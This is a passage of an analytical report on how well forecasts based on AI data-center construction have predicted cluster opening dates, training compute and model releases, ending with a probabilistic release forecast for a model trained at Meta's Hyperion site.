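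These figures are fragile. Four of the 13 models are versions of DeepSeek's V3 or R1, which share a base, and the estimate for GPT-5 could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Without Grok 4, which used by far the most compute, the share that compute alone explains falls from 14% to 3%, while the gain from a tenfold increase in compute at a given date rises to 6 points. GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and GPT-5.5 are missing because the page has no compute estimate for them. Epoch AI has much less compute data for closed models than for open ones, especially recent ones.

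The direct test has even fewer cases. Llama 4, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4.5 are only weakly linked to a single new cluster. Excluding them leaves four models in the table, GPT-4, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-5.5, and only one of these was a clear jump in capability.

A small effect could also go undetected. If ten times the compute adds 4 to 6 points, a run twice as large as the last one adds 1.3 to 1.8. Record-setting models ordinarily deviate from the trend by about 1 point, so the effect of a doubling would hardly stand out even if the scaling laws held perfectly. GPT-4 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-3, and no new cluster since has brought an increase of that size in one step.

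## How accurate have forecasts based on data-center construction been?

Forecasts based on construction have usually been right about which sites companies would build and roughly how large they would become, but their dates have been too early. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected five sites to reach one gigawatt between January and July 2026. The typical site was four months late, and two had still not reached one gigawatt by late November 2026. Outsiders' predicted release dates for models have been off by up to about four months, mostly because clusters were late. Developers have made the largest errors. The first release date Elon Musk gave for Grok 5 passed 11 months ago, and the model is still not out.

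A forecast of a model's release date can be wrong because the cluster came online late or because the developer took longer than expected to release the model after that. The two errors are scored separately below, as are forecasts of capability.

### The first one-gigawatt sites

On 4 November 2025 Epoch AI forecast the month in which each of five American sites would pass 1 GW of total facility power. Most of its later figures are for IT power, so the table multiplies those by 1.3, which Epoch AI gives as the typical ratio of total facility power to IT power. For Abilene, the table uses the estimate of 147 MW per building. Each site's power is also assumed to have grown in proportion to its computing capacity.

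| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | On the latest data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 23 March 2026 (1.1 GW) | 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 (1.2 GW) | 4 months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, "borderline" | Not by late November (0.8 GW) | At least 8 months late |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not by late November (0.9 GW) | At least 6 months late |
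| Abilene | July 2026 | 1 November 2026, an estimate (1.2 GW) | 4 months late |

The figure for New Carlisle matches the 1.1 GW that Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI's Updated Data Centers Database* quotes from the database in May 2026. The forecast for Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch AI then listed as Fayetteville, was wrong mainly about size. The site's last two buildings started running in June, three months after the forecast date, but the current site is probably too small to reach 1 GW. Even with 50% overhead, the top of the usual range, it would draw about 0.95 GW. With the same overhead, Prometheus would draw just over 1 GW.

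Epoch AI made these forecasts only two to eight months ahead. For the three sites that reached 1 GW, the wait was 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as it expected. All five errors are in the same direction, which would happen by chance 1 time in 16 if sites were equally likely to be early or late and their errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, since the same shortages affect many sites.

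Some of the bias comes from Epoch AI's definition of each milestone as the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached the threshold. A forecaster who treats that date as the most likely one will be too early more often than not.

### How the score changes with the data

The outcomes used to judge these forecasts are also estimates. The Prometheus forecast would have looked nearly right in June 2026. At that time, Epoch AI used the method above to estimate the site's capacity in late May at about 0.9 GW, and expected the site to reach a million H100-equivalents by October. The October revision cut the May figure to about 0.5 GW.

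Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene changed within about a month. In April 2026 it listed 0.6 GW as running and expected completion in the third quarter, but by May it listed 0.3 GW and the fourth quarter. The lower figure agrees with *Where Are All The Data Centers*, a skeptical account of the buildout from Where's Your Ed At. *Where Are All The Data Centers* cites people with direct knowledge of the site, who described two buildings in operation and a finished third with barely any equipment inside, which would have looked complete in a satellite image.

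### Where forecasts of clusters did well

Epoch AI was more accurate about size. In the November 2025 article, it predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 had 1.475 million and was the largest in the database. Epoch AI also expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in March 2026, and now dates it to 16 April, about a month late.

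Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, predicted in 2025 that the Abilene site would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, drawing about a gigawatt. Eight buildings with 50,000 chips each would hold 400,000 in total, so his forecast was right if the last two opened in November.

A data center's final size is easier to forecast than its completion date because the developer settles the size early, in permits, power contracts and the site layout. Later problems can still change the date.

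At least one forecast was too low. In early 2025 Bloomberg reported that Abilene would have only 64,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units by the end of 2026. Even if each unit meant two GPUs, the six buildings that Oracle had delivered by September held more than twice that many. Nesov concluded at the time that, if the report was correct, OpenAI would have to train on Microsoft's machines in 2025. A model with 100 times GPT-4's compute probably would not arrive that year, so "GPT-5" would be the name of something smaller. GPT-5 does appear to have been smaller, but Epoch AI attributes that mainly to new training methods, so Nesov was right partly by luck.

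### Companies' own construction dates

The companies building the sites were also too optimistic. In July 2025 the chief executive of Crusoe, Abilene's developer, said the site's remaining six buildings would come online in just over 200 days, which means late January or February 2026. The first two started in late May and the last two in about November, so the full set was around nine months late. Nesov noted at the time that "coming online" might mean only that the buildings were ready for chips, and that installing the chips would then take until May or June. This more cautious estimate was still about five months early for the last building.

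According to the same Epoch AI article, SpaceXAI, then called xAI, expected Colossus 2 to take 12 months to go from the start of construction to 1 GW. It took 15 to 16 months, which was still very fast. The sites Epoch AI was tracking ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

Delays are common across the industry. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50% of the 140 projects due in 2026 would be late or never built, according to Hiar (2026) in *Data center construction delays grow*. Index.vn's *Billions cannot buy time* reported that the analysis firm SynMax considered nearly 40% of American projects due that year at risk and expected large sites to miss their deadlines by more than three months. Executives cited in the article blamed licensing and shortages of skilled workers, electricity and equipment. Epoch AI's five sites fit SynMax's estimate well.

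OpenAI and Oracle denied that their sites were late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*. Oracle said that every data center it was developing for OpenAI was on time. That could be true even though Abilene missed Epoch AI's date, because Oracle's contract may set a later date. Outsiders rarely see those contracts, so they cannot always tell whether a project is late or they misjudged its schedule.

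### Outsiders' dates for models

In an online exchange in 2025, before any building at Abilene was running, one participant predicted from the construction plans that the site would have 100,000 Blackwell chips by summer. The participant expected that OpenAI could then train a model with about 10²⁷ FLOP and that the training would be done by around the end of the year.

The 100,000 chips were running on about 24 December 2025, some five months later than forecast. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. According to press reports, pretraining ended in March, so the model was about three months late by that measure and nearly four by its release. OpenAI therefore took slightly less time than the forecaster had allowed, and the whole error came from the cluster's delay. However, OpenAI may have pretrained the model elsewhere, in which case events didn't happen in the order the forecast described.

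The compute estimate has held up better than the date. In mid-2026, Nesov estimated that the largest pretraining run for any current model used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and thought GPT-5.5 might have used that much. OpenAI has not published a figure.

Later forecasts were more accurate. In late 2025 some observers expected the first Blackwell-trained models in early to mid-2026, and GPT-5.5 was released in April. When they made this forecast, large numbers of Blackwell chips were already running at several sites, so they did not have to guess when the clusters would open. The forecast also came only about half a year before the release.

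In late 2024, about a year and a half before GPT-5.5, Nesov wrote that companies already seemed to be building gigawatt data centers and that models from them would plausibly start arriving in 2026. He had the year right, but GPT-5.5 came from a site with 0.3 GW running and 1.2 GW planned. Colossus 2 had just passed 1 GW when SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, but the model probably used only part of one cluster there.

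His compute forecast was too high. He calculated that a gigawatt of Blackwell chips could train a model with 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a few months, more than five times his own mid-2026 estimate for the largest run. His hardware arithmetic was reasonable, but developers started training the 2026 models as soon as the first buildings were ready, before a full gigawatt was available.

### The compute forecast in AI 2027

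*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, came with a forecast of leading companies' computing power. In that forecast, an early version of the fictional model Agent-2 uses 10²⁸ FLOP, in 16-bit precision, in late 2026. Nesov replied that 10²⁸ was the most anyone could reach by then, and only with 2 GW of Blackwell chips.

Probably no released model has been trained with close to 10²⁸ FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. If they were GB200s, 100,000 of them at 40% utilization would need about three years to deliver that much compute, and 300,000 would need about one year. Even all the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, about 1.74 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, would have taken five and a half months, with none left for customers or experiments.

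A company could still have a training run of this size under way, since the forecast concerned a fictional internal model and outsiders cannot see runs in progress. But the run would take more than nine months using all eight buildings at Abilene, so if it started there when the last buildings opened, it would end in the second half of 2027. The forecast therefore looks at least half a year early, unless OpenAI or a rival has combined several of its largest sites.

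### Musk's dates for Grok

A developer knows exactly when its chips are running, so its own forecasts show how well anyone can predict a model's release date when the cluster's status is known. Musk has publicly predicted more dates than any other head of an AI company.

| Date of the forecast | What Musk expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Grok 5 before the end of 2025 | Not released |
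| November 2025 | Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | Not released |
| Before Grok 4.5's release | Grok 4.5 in two to three weeks | About six weeks |
| June 2026 | A new model trained from scratch every month until the end of 2026 | Releases in July, August and September, not all from scratch |
| Before September 2026 | Grok 4.7 on 12 September | About ten days late |
| 24 September 2026 | A model at the level of Claude Fable or GPT-6 in two to three months | Due by 24 December |
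| 10 November 2026 | Grok 5 better than Claude Opus 5.5 in two to three months | Due by February 2027 |

The first two dates for Grok 5 come from IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large it Could Redefine Who* (2026). If Grok 5 appears within the latest window, it will be 12 to 13 months later than Musk first promised. He made that forecast less than five months before the promised date.

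Late construction explains little of the delay. SpaceXAI already had a cluster of 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 when Musk gave the second date, and the site's capacity had quadrupled by June 2026. The company has not explained why the model was late. Its tenants may have taken some of the chips, and it was also training several other models.

The smaller Grok models better illustrate what goes wrong. Grok 4.7 was delayed because its reinforcement learning may have penalized long answers too heavily, causing the model to give up early on hard tasks and not check its work carefully, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). Musk said in the same week that Grok 4.8 was about to finish its initial training and start reinforcement learning.

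Eight weeks later Grok 4.8 was still in RL. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that the company had rewritten its RL and serving software in C and C++, and that engineers had spent a lot of time cleaning the fine-tuning examples. On 29 November the model was still in beta testing with no release date, according to Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026). By then it had spent more than ten weeks in the stages after pretraining, roughly twice as long as Grok 3 did. Someone watching Colossus 2 from outside could not have seen any of this.

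Musk's record on announced dates is probably worse than other developers'. He is known for ambitious deadlines, and since SpaceX went public he has had shareholders to impress. OpenAI replaced its cancelled October model within weeks, but it announces far fewer dates in advance, so it has fewer chances to miss one.

Outsiders who rely on a developer's dates repeat its errors. In late 2025 Nesov argued that xAI, with fewer users than OpenAI, might be able to serve a Grok 5 of 6 trillion parameters at a reasonable price from early 2026. He assumed the model would be trained by about January, but it wasn't, so his argument about serving remains untested. The Grok models that followed were much smaller. Grok 4.8 has 2.5 trillion parameters according to Musk, and the base model that probably became Grok 4.5 reportedly has 1.5 trillion.

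### Forecasts of capability

Outsiders have used data-center construction to forecast chips, power, compute and sometimes parameter counts, but few have used it to predict how well a particular model would score. Forecasts of parameter counts are hard to check because most companies do not publish them. For example, Nesov suggested in late 2025 that Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5 might have tens of trillions of parameters, but people outside Google and Anthropic cannot check this.

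Developers make stronger claims about capability, and the results have been mixed. In March 2026 Sam Altman hoped that the model then training at Abilene would be the best in the world. GPT-5.5 Pro took the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and held it for almost seven weeks, although some of Anthropic's customers already had a preview of Claude Mythos.

SpaceXAI's claims have been less reliable. On the day Grok 4.6 was released, Hall (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* that the company claimed the model was level with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. On the ECI, it scored about 5 points below GPT-5.6 Sol and 6 below Fable 5, a gap of four to five months at the usual rate of progress. Grok 4.6 could still have matched those models on some benchmarks.

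Musk's forecast dates for the next models have also slipped. In September he said he was "cautiously optimistic" about a model at the level of Fable or GPT-6 in two to three months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026). In November, when a user asked how Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5, he answered "Not as good" and said he expected to overtake it, again in two to three months. Anthropic had released a stronger model, Fable 5.2, the day before. Rivals usually release better models while a developer is still working to match their current ones.

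### Which step failed most

| What people forecast | Typical error | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cluster | Small for Colossus 2 and Abilene; Fairwater Atlanta below 1 GW | Mixed |
| Date of the cluster | About 4 months; from 1 month to 9 | Always late |
| Date of the model, by outsiders | 0 to 4 months | Late or on time |
| Date of the model, by Musk | From about 10 days to more than 11 months | Mostly late |
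| Compute of the largest training run | Up to 5 times | Too high |

Forecasts were most often wrong about when the cluster would open, but the largest single error came from the stages after it opened. An outsider who predicts a model's release date from data-center construction can make both kinds of error. The two can be separated cleanly only in the forecast for Abilene, where the cluster opened late and the developer then made up a little of the time.

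The table covers only a handful of forecasts, mostly by well-informed people or about famous sites. Forecasters also tend to describe sites that companies have already announced, and those announcements come with optimistic dates. A forecast based on land clearing alone, without a company schedule, might have a larger error, but such forecasts would be less likely to err consistently in one direction.

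### Forecasts that are not yet due

In 2025, Nesov expected companies to start training on Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, in late 2026 at the earliest and much more likely in 2027, perhaps not until the second half. *AI 2027* forecast that Rubin chips would come into use in early 2027. Neither date has passed. Even if Nesov is right about when training starts, the first models trained on Rubin could reach customers several months later.

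Cottier's *Largest AI Data Center* (Epoch AI, June 2026) forecasts that no site will have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI lists Google's Goodnight site at 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids at 3.5 million in November and Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million in January 2028.

In November 2025 Epoch AI wrote that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027 if current trends held. If the new sites open on the dates above, only Cedar Rapids would be large enough on its own by then, and it would open that same month. A run of that size would almost certainly have to span several sites, and this would be even more likely if the new ones open four months late.

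According to Epoch AI, five of OpenAI's other Stargate sites, totaling about 8 GW, are all projected to be completed in the fourth quarter of 2028. Construction at these sites began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and their planned sizes range from 1.2 to 2.2 GW. Given these differences, the shared date seems to be a rough estimate for the whole program, and all five sites are unlikely to finish on schedule.

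## How far ahead can a model be forecast from a cluster still being built?

Outsiders can see from construction that a very large cluster is coming one and a half to four years before it opens, but they can predict the release date of the model that follows only to within about nine months either way. For Hyperion, Meta's next flagship cluster, under construction in Louisiana, the calculation below gives a median release date of December 2028, with an 80% range of February 2028 to August 2029. There is about a 30% chance that no flagship model follows by the end of 2029.

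### Adding up the notice

If a site takes a year to build and the owner releases a model six months after it opens, outsiders could have 18 months' warning. They get less if they don't notice the site straight away:

advance notice = construction time + lag − time before outsiders notice the site

For three past models, the table gives the notice available to someone who spotted the site on the first day of building work.

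| Model and cluster | Construction time | Lag | Most notice possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips) | 4 months | 5.5 months | 9.5 months |
| Grok 4.5 (Colossus 2, second cluster) | 13.2 months | 3.1 months | 16.3 months |
| GPT-5.5 (Abilene, first building) | 12 months | 6.9 months | About 19 months |

The Abilene figure is measured from September 2024, when the developer started constructing the first two buildings, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Land clearing began earlier, so a careful observer could have had a little more than 19 months of warning.

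Outsiders usually had less notice than this. xAI put Colossus 1 in an existing factory, so there was no land clearing to see from above. Microsoft first described its work on GPT-4's cluster a day before OpenAI released the model, so outsiders learned of it only after construction and nearly all of the lag had passed. Outsiders have noticed clusters sooner since November 2025, when Epoch AI opened its database of data centers. Its older database relied mainly on company disclosures and press reports.

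### What outsiders can learn, and when

Permits and utility filings are often the first sign of a new cluster, because companies need permission and power before they can build. An air-quality permit application lists the capacity of each backup generator and often the number of buildings, which gives a rough final size before there is anything to photograph. Total generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but Epoch AI warns that it is sometimes much lower than the peak, especially at the largest sites. Some local governments put no permits online, so outsiders have little evidence until building starts.

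Satellite images show how far construction has progressed. New low-resolution images are available about every three days, although clouds can hide the ground. Counting the fans on cooling equipment requires a resolution of 30 cm or better. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. But cooling equipment can be in place for months before any chips run, and the images can't identify who uses the site.

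Company statements can fill that gap by naming the user, the purpose and sometimes the chips. Companies choose when to make them, though, and they have reasons to give large sizes and early dates. Hyperion shows how the three kinds of evidence build up:

| Date | Evidence | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | Land clearing begins | Something very large is under way |
| 14 July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg names Hyperion and gives a size of up to 5 GW | Owner and purpose, but no date |
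| October 2025 | Meta announces a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital | Up to $27 billion for development |
| 19 October 2025 | Image of foundations that match published drawings | Layout of the site |
| February 2026 | Press report of more than 3,700 workers, with plans for 5,000 | Building at full pace |
| 19 April 2026 | Roofs on buildings 1 and 2, with cooling well advanced | First buildings nearly finished |
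| 1 December 2026 (expected) | Grid equipment for 1.8 GW in service | Power before chips |
| 1 January 2028 (expected) | First phase running | Start of the lag |

The construction dates come from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, Zuckerberg's statement from SiliconANGLE (2025), and the financing and workforce figures from Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg named Hyperion almost seven months after land clearing began. Some local filings may have been public sooner, so outsiders could have noticed the project in less than seven months.

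Good evidence about a site can stop being useful for forecasting a particular company's models if the site's user changes. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene after construction had begun. Building continued, and Epoch AI now lists Microsoft as the owner and user of that part of the site, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents due in November 2027. A forecast of an OpenAI model's size based on the expansion would have been wrong even though construction went ahead.

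### How long construction takes

Epoch AI measures construction times by recording three milestones for each site: the start of land clearing or building work, the first sign that the site is running, and the earliest date on which total facility power reaches 1 GW. In November 2025, it gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the first milestone to the third, based on both past and projected dates. In that month's newsletter, Epoch AI (2025) said its main finding was that build times of two years or less are possible.

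Later evidence gives these times for four sites:

| Site | Building work began | First chips running | 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 (8 months) | June 2026 (15.5 months) |
| Abilene | September 2024, first two buildings | September 2025 (12 months) | November 2026 (26 months) |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | October 2025 (42 months) | About April 2027, expected (60 months) |
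| Hyperion | December 2024 | January 2028, expected (36 months) | January 2028, expected (36 months) |

The dates for 1 GW are approximate. Permits and images are snapshots, so a site may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when one of them first shows it above 1 GW. The dates for Prometheus also assume that total facility power is 1.3 times IT power.

Counting from the start of construction can overestimate how long a cluster takes to build, as it would for Meta's Prometheus. Meta cleared land for the first two buildings in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it probably planned an ordinary data center and turned the site into an AI cluster later.

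The time to the first chips matters more for estimating a model's release date than the time to 1 GW, because a developer can start training on part of a site. At Colossus 2, the first chips took half as long as the full gigawatt. The fastest gigawatt took about 15 months, which limits how soon an unexpected site could reach that size. A company that broke ground in December 2026 and matched that speed would reach 1 GW in about March 2028.

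### What will open by 2028

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, by fitting a line to the logarithm of the largest site's capacity. Pilz and colleagues had found a doubling every nine months for the leading AI supercomputers, using data from 2019 to 2025.

The seven-month doubling time is based on few sites. When Epoch AI randomly varied the dates and capacities within their likely errors, 90% of the fits gave growth between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or doubling times between ten and five months. The series also included two records for Prometheus that later revisions removed. A refit without them, and with Colossus 2's June 2026 expansion, gives a doubling time of about six and a half months, so the result does not depend on Prometheus.

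Part of the growth in computing at record sites comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled only every ten months. Together with the growth in computing, this implies that computing per megawatt at record sites rises by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

The fitted trend puts the largest site at almost 3 million H100-equivalents by July 2027, but construction evidence suggests a smaller figure. No known site will be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of that year, and Colossus 2 should have only about 1.8 million after its third building opens in February. The construction evidence deserves more weight because a site would already have to be well under way to open by July. Epoch AI thinks it has found most of the record-setting sites, although it may have missed a large one outside the United States.

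| Site | Expected date | H100-equivalents expected | Final IT power planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2027 | 1.8 million | 1,531 MW |
| Google's Goodnight | October 2027 | 2.0 million | |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 2.3 million | |
| Hyperion | January 2028 | 4.1 million | 1,632 MW |
| New Carlisle | March 2028 | 1.7 million | 1,925 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Second quarter of 2028 | About 5 million (2025 estimate) | 2,263 MW |

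The power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. In June, Epoch AI expected Cedar Rapids and Hyperion to bring the record back to its trend in late 2027 or early 2028. It has since cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The return to trend now depends mainly on Hyperion, but its 4.1 million H100-equivalents would still be below the fitted line, which reaches about 5 million in January 2028.

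Hyperion's size is uncertain too. The projection implies about 2,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, twice the figure for Abilene, so it must be based on a newer generation of chips. With chips like Abilene's, Hyperion would have about 2 million H100-equivalents.

By these projections, the first model trained at a single site much larger than Colossus 2 is unlikely to arrive before spring 2028, assuming a developer needs about seven months to turn a new cluster into a model. A developer could still do a larger run sooner by combining several sites.

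### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

Epoch AI argues in its essay on lead times that bigger projects will take longer. Its best guess is that each tenfold increase in the scale of a company's computing adds about a year to the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model. The estimate comes from asking what a company has to wait for at each level of spending:

| Spending on compute | What the company waits for | Estimated wait |
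|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The wait grows by four to five years over the four tenfold steps from $30 million to $300 billion, so the table implies slightly more than a year per step. This doesn't match the essay's closing caveat, which gives eight months per step as the main estimate and four months as a plausible alternative.

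The argument also assumes that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because nobody knows how much a much larger model will earn. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting model to reach customers, and then decide on the next. Longer construction makes each round slower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing stock, worth over $15 billion in mid-2025 and growing 2.2-fold a year, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if that growth continued and around 2035 if the longer waits slowed it.

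One objection is that investors may not have to wait for deployment if benchmarks get better at predicting what a model will earn. Companies can also shorten the wait by applying for permits before they have funding, or by spending heavily to build faster, as xAI did when it built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be smaller than its estimate but doubts that companies can avoid a slowdown.

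SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites allow a rough test, because the same company built both in a hurry. Colossus 1 took 4 months to reach 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 took 15.5 months to reach 1.1 million. The 11-fold increase added 11.5 months, close to the estimate of a year. This is only one pair of sites, and the comparison uses computing capacity, while the essay's table uses money. Size is not the only influence on build time, since Prometheus is smaller than Colossus 2 and has taken much longer.

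If the rule holds, advance notice will grow. At a doubling every seven months, the record site becomes ten times larger in just under two years, and a site that size would take about a year longer to build. The extra notice comes entirely from construction, which outsiders can see, rather than from the lag. The gain is smaller for a company that opens its site in stages, because its first buildings may still be ready within a year.

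The rule applies to a company's total computing stock, not to the size of one training run. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two just by giving training a larger share of their chips, a change that a forecaster watching construction would not see.

### The pooled lags

The two tables of past clusters give a usable lag for six of them, from 3.1 months for Grok 4.5 to 10–14 months for GPT-4. The median is 5.8 months, counting GPT-4 as 12 months and Llama 3.1 as its minimum of 6. This excludes five clusters with a known opening date but no publicly linked model. By the end of November 2026, three of them (Prometheus, Fairwater Atlanta and the first cluster at Colossus 2) had been running for more than 13 months, and New Carlisle for 17. The fifth, Meta's 100,000-chip cluster of 2024, took at least 17 months to produce its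 first flagship, if it ever produced one.

All five have already waited longer than the longest of the six known lags, so counting them as still waiting puts them at the end of the list. The median of the 11 is then the sixth-shortest lag, GPT-4's.

| How the clusters are counted | Clusters | With a model | Median | Range of known lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a known model | 6 | 6 | 5.8 months | 3.1 to 12 months |
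| Others counted as still waiting | 11 | 6 | 12 months | 3.1 to 12 months |
| Plausible hidden links counted as real | 11 | 9 | 6.9 months | 3.1 to 12 months |

The last row uses the longest plausible lag for each company, assuming that Meta trained Muse Spark at Prometheus, Anthropic trained Fable 5 at New Carlisle, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Fairwater Atlanta. No public evidence confirms any of these links, but it would be strange if all three companies had trained nothing important at such large sites for over a year.

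The best estimate of the median is about 7 months, within a range of 6 to 12. Including GPT-3 and GPT-4.5, whose starting dates are too uncertain for the main list, does not change the 12-month figure.

Three of the six known lags are from SpaceXAI, which has been unusually fast. Meta has only one known lag, and it is a lower bound. A forecast for a Meta site should therefore give substantial probability to a lag longer than 7 months.

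### Will the next lags be shorter or longer?

The main reason to expect shorter lags is that developers can run reinforcement learning (RL) on an existing base model, as xAI appears to have done for Grok 4. A lag of three to four months is realistic with about a month of RL and under two months of testing. Starting training on part of a site can shorten the wait further. For example, a quarter of Hyperion would have about as much computing power as all eight buildings at Abilene.

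Pretraining runs, however, are getting longer. Grok 3's took about four months in 2024. If runs keep lengthening 1.4-fold a year, one that starts in 2028 would take about a year. The best length on Epoch AI's model is 8.6 months, which would still add four or five months to the lag of a model pretrained from scratch. New chips can add more time, as the first GB200 racks did. The safety pauses of 2026 mostly added weeks, though replacing a model that fails its tests can take much longer.

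RL on an existing base model can produce a better model quickly, while a new base model that uses most of a giant site will probably take longer than the pooled median. A forecaster usually doesn't know which the company plans. For Hyperion, it seems reasonable to keep 7 months as the middle value and give equal weight to a fast case of 4 months and a slow case of 12.

### A forecast for Hyperion

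The forecast starts from Epoch AI's date for the first phase, 1 January 2028, which comes from a Meta blog post. Epoch AI also gave January 2028 in November 2025, so the date has not slipped in more than a year. In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI had earlier expected the site in late 2029 or 2030, but the newer date has much better evidence, including finished roofs.

Past forecasts suggest adding some months for delay. Clusters typically opened about 4 months later than outsiders expected, though those forecasts were made only 2 to 8 months ahead. Longer-range forecasts have missed by more. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully running by September 2027, and it now expects the second quarter of 2028, at least seven months later. Meta's Prometheus is on course to reach 1 GW about 11 months after the original forecast.

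Hyperion could also start early. Buildings 1 and 2 had roofs by April 2026. Epoch AI usually allows 150 days from roof to operation, so they could have been running by September, though the grid equipment was not due until 1 December. Meta's schedule may be later because it is waiting for newer chips, or because its "first phase" covers more buildings. If Meta fills the first buildings with chips before the rest are ready, the cluster will have enough capacity for a very large training run well before 2028.

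The forecast uses three possibilities for the opening and three for the lag, with weights that are judgments based on the evidence above. Multiplying the weights gives the chance of each combination:

| Enough of the site running | Model 4 months later (30%) | Model 7 months later (40%) | Model 12 months later (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months early (20%) | November 2027 (6%) | February 2028 (8%) | July 2028 (6%) |
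| 4 months late (50%) | September 2028 (15%) | December 2028 (20%) | May 2029 (15%) |
| 12 months late (30%) | May 2029 (9%) | August 2029 (12%) | January 2030 (9%) |

The cumulative probability is 35% by September 2028 and 55% by December, so the median is December 2028. The 80% range, which leaves out roughly the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from February 2028 to August 2029.

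All of these dates assume that a flagship follows. In the pool, five of 11 clusters (45%) had no known model, or two of 11 (18%) if the plausible hidden links are real. Meta owns Hyperion and plans to use it itself, which makes a lease to a competitor less likely than at Colossus 1. But Meta has trained one giant model that it never released, and Epoch AI speculates that Meta will use Cedar Rapids too, where it could train its next flagship instead. A fair middle estimate is a 30% chance that no flagship comes from Hyperion by the end of 2029.

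With that 30% included, the chance that Meta will have released a flagship trained at Hyperion by December 2028 is about 39% (70% of 55%), and it doesn't pass 50% until about May 2029.

Construction takes 36 months on the current schedule. Adding 4 months for delay and 7 for the lag puts the median release date about 47 months after land clearing. Meta named the site 7 months after land clearing, which leaves about 40 months of advance notice. A forecaster starting in December 2026 has about two years until the median release date.

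### What would change the forecast

Evidence that settles one of the uncertain steps moves the median by several months:

| Observation | Median release date, if a flagship follows |
|---|---|
| Chips running in the first buildings by mid-2027 | February 2028 |
| No chips running on 1 January 2028 | May 2029 |
| Meta pretrains the model elsewhere and uses Hyperion only for RL | September 2028 |
| Meta plans a very long pretraining run at Hyperion | May 2029 |

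The first two are the easiest to check from outside. Paved ground and fewer construction vehicles would be a hint, but infrared drone images would be better evidence, as they were at Prometheus. The newest high-resolution image in Epoch AI's entry dates from April 2026, so one new image could change the forecast more than anything published since then.

Statements from Meta would help most in forecasting the later steps. If Meta announced that it had finished pretraining a model at Hyperion, the release would probably be less than three months away, judging by Grok 3 and GPT-5.5, and most of the range above could be ruled out. If Meta leased a large part of the site to another developer, or said it would train its next flagship at Cedar Rapids, the 30% chance of no flagship should rise, perhaps to more than half.

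News about chips would change the model's expected size more than its expected release date. If Meta filled Hyperion with chips like those at Abilene, the site would have half the projected capacity, but it might open sooner because Meta would not have to wait for a new generation of chips.
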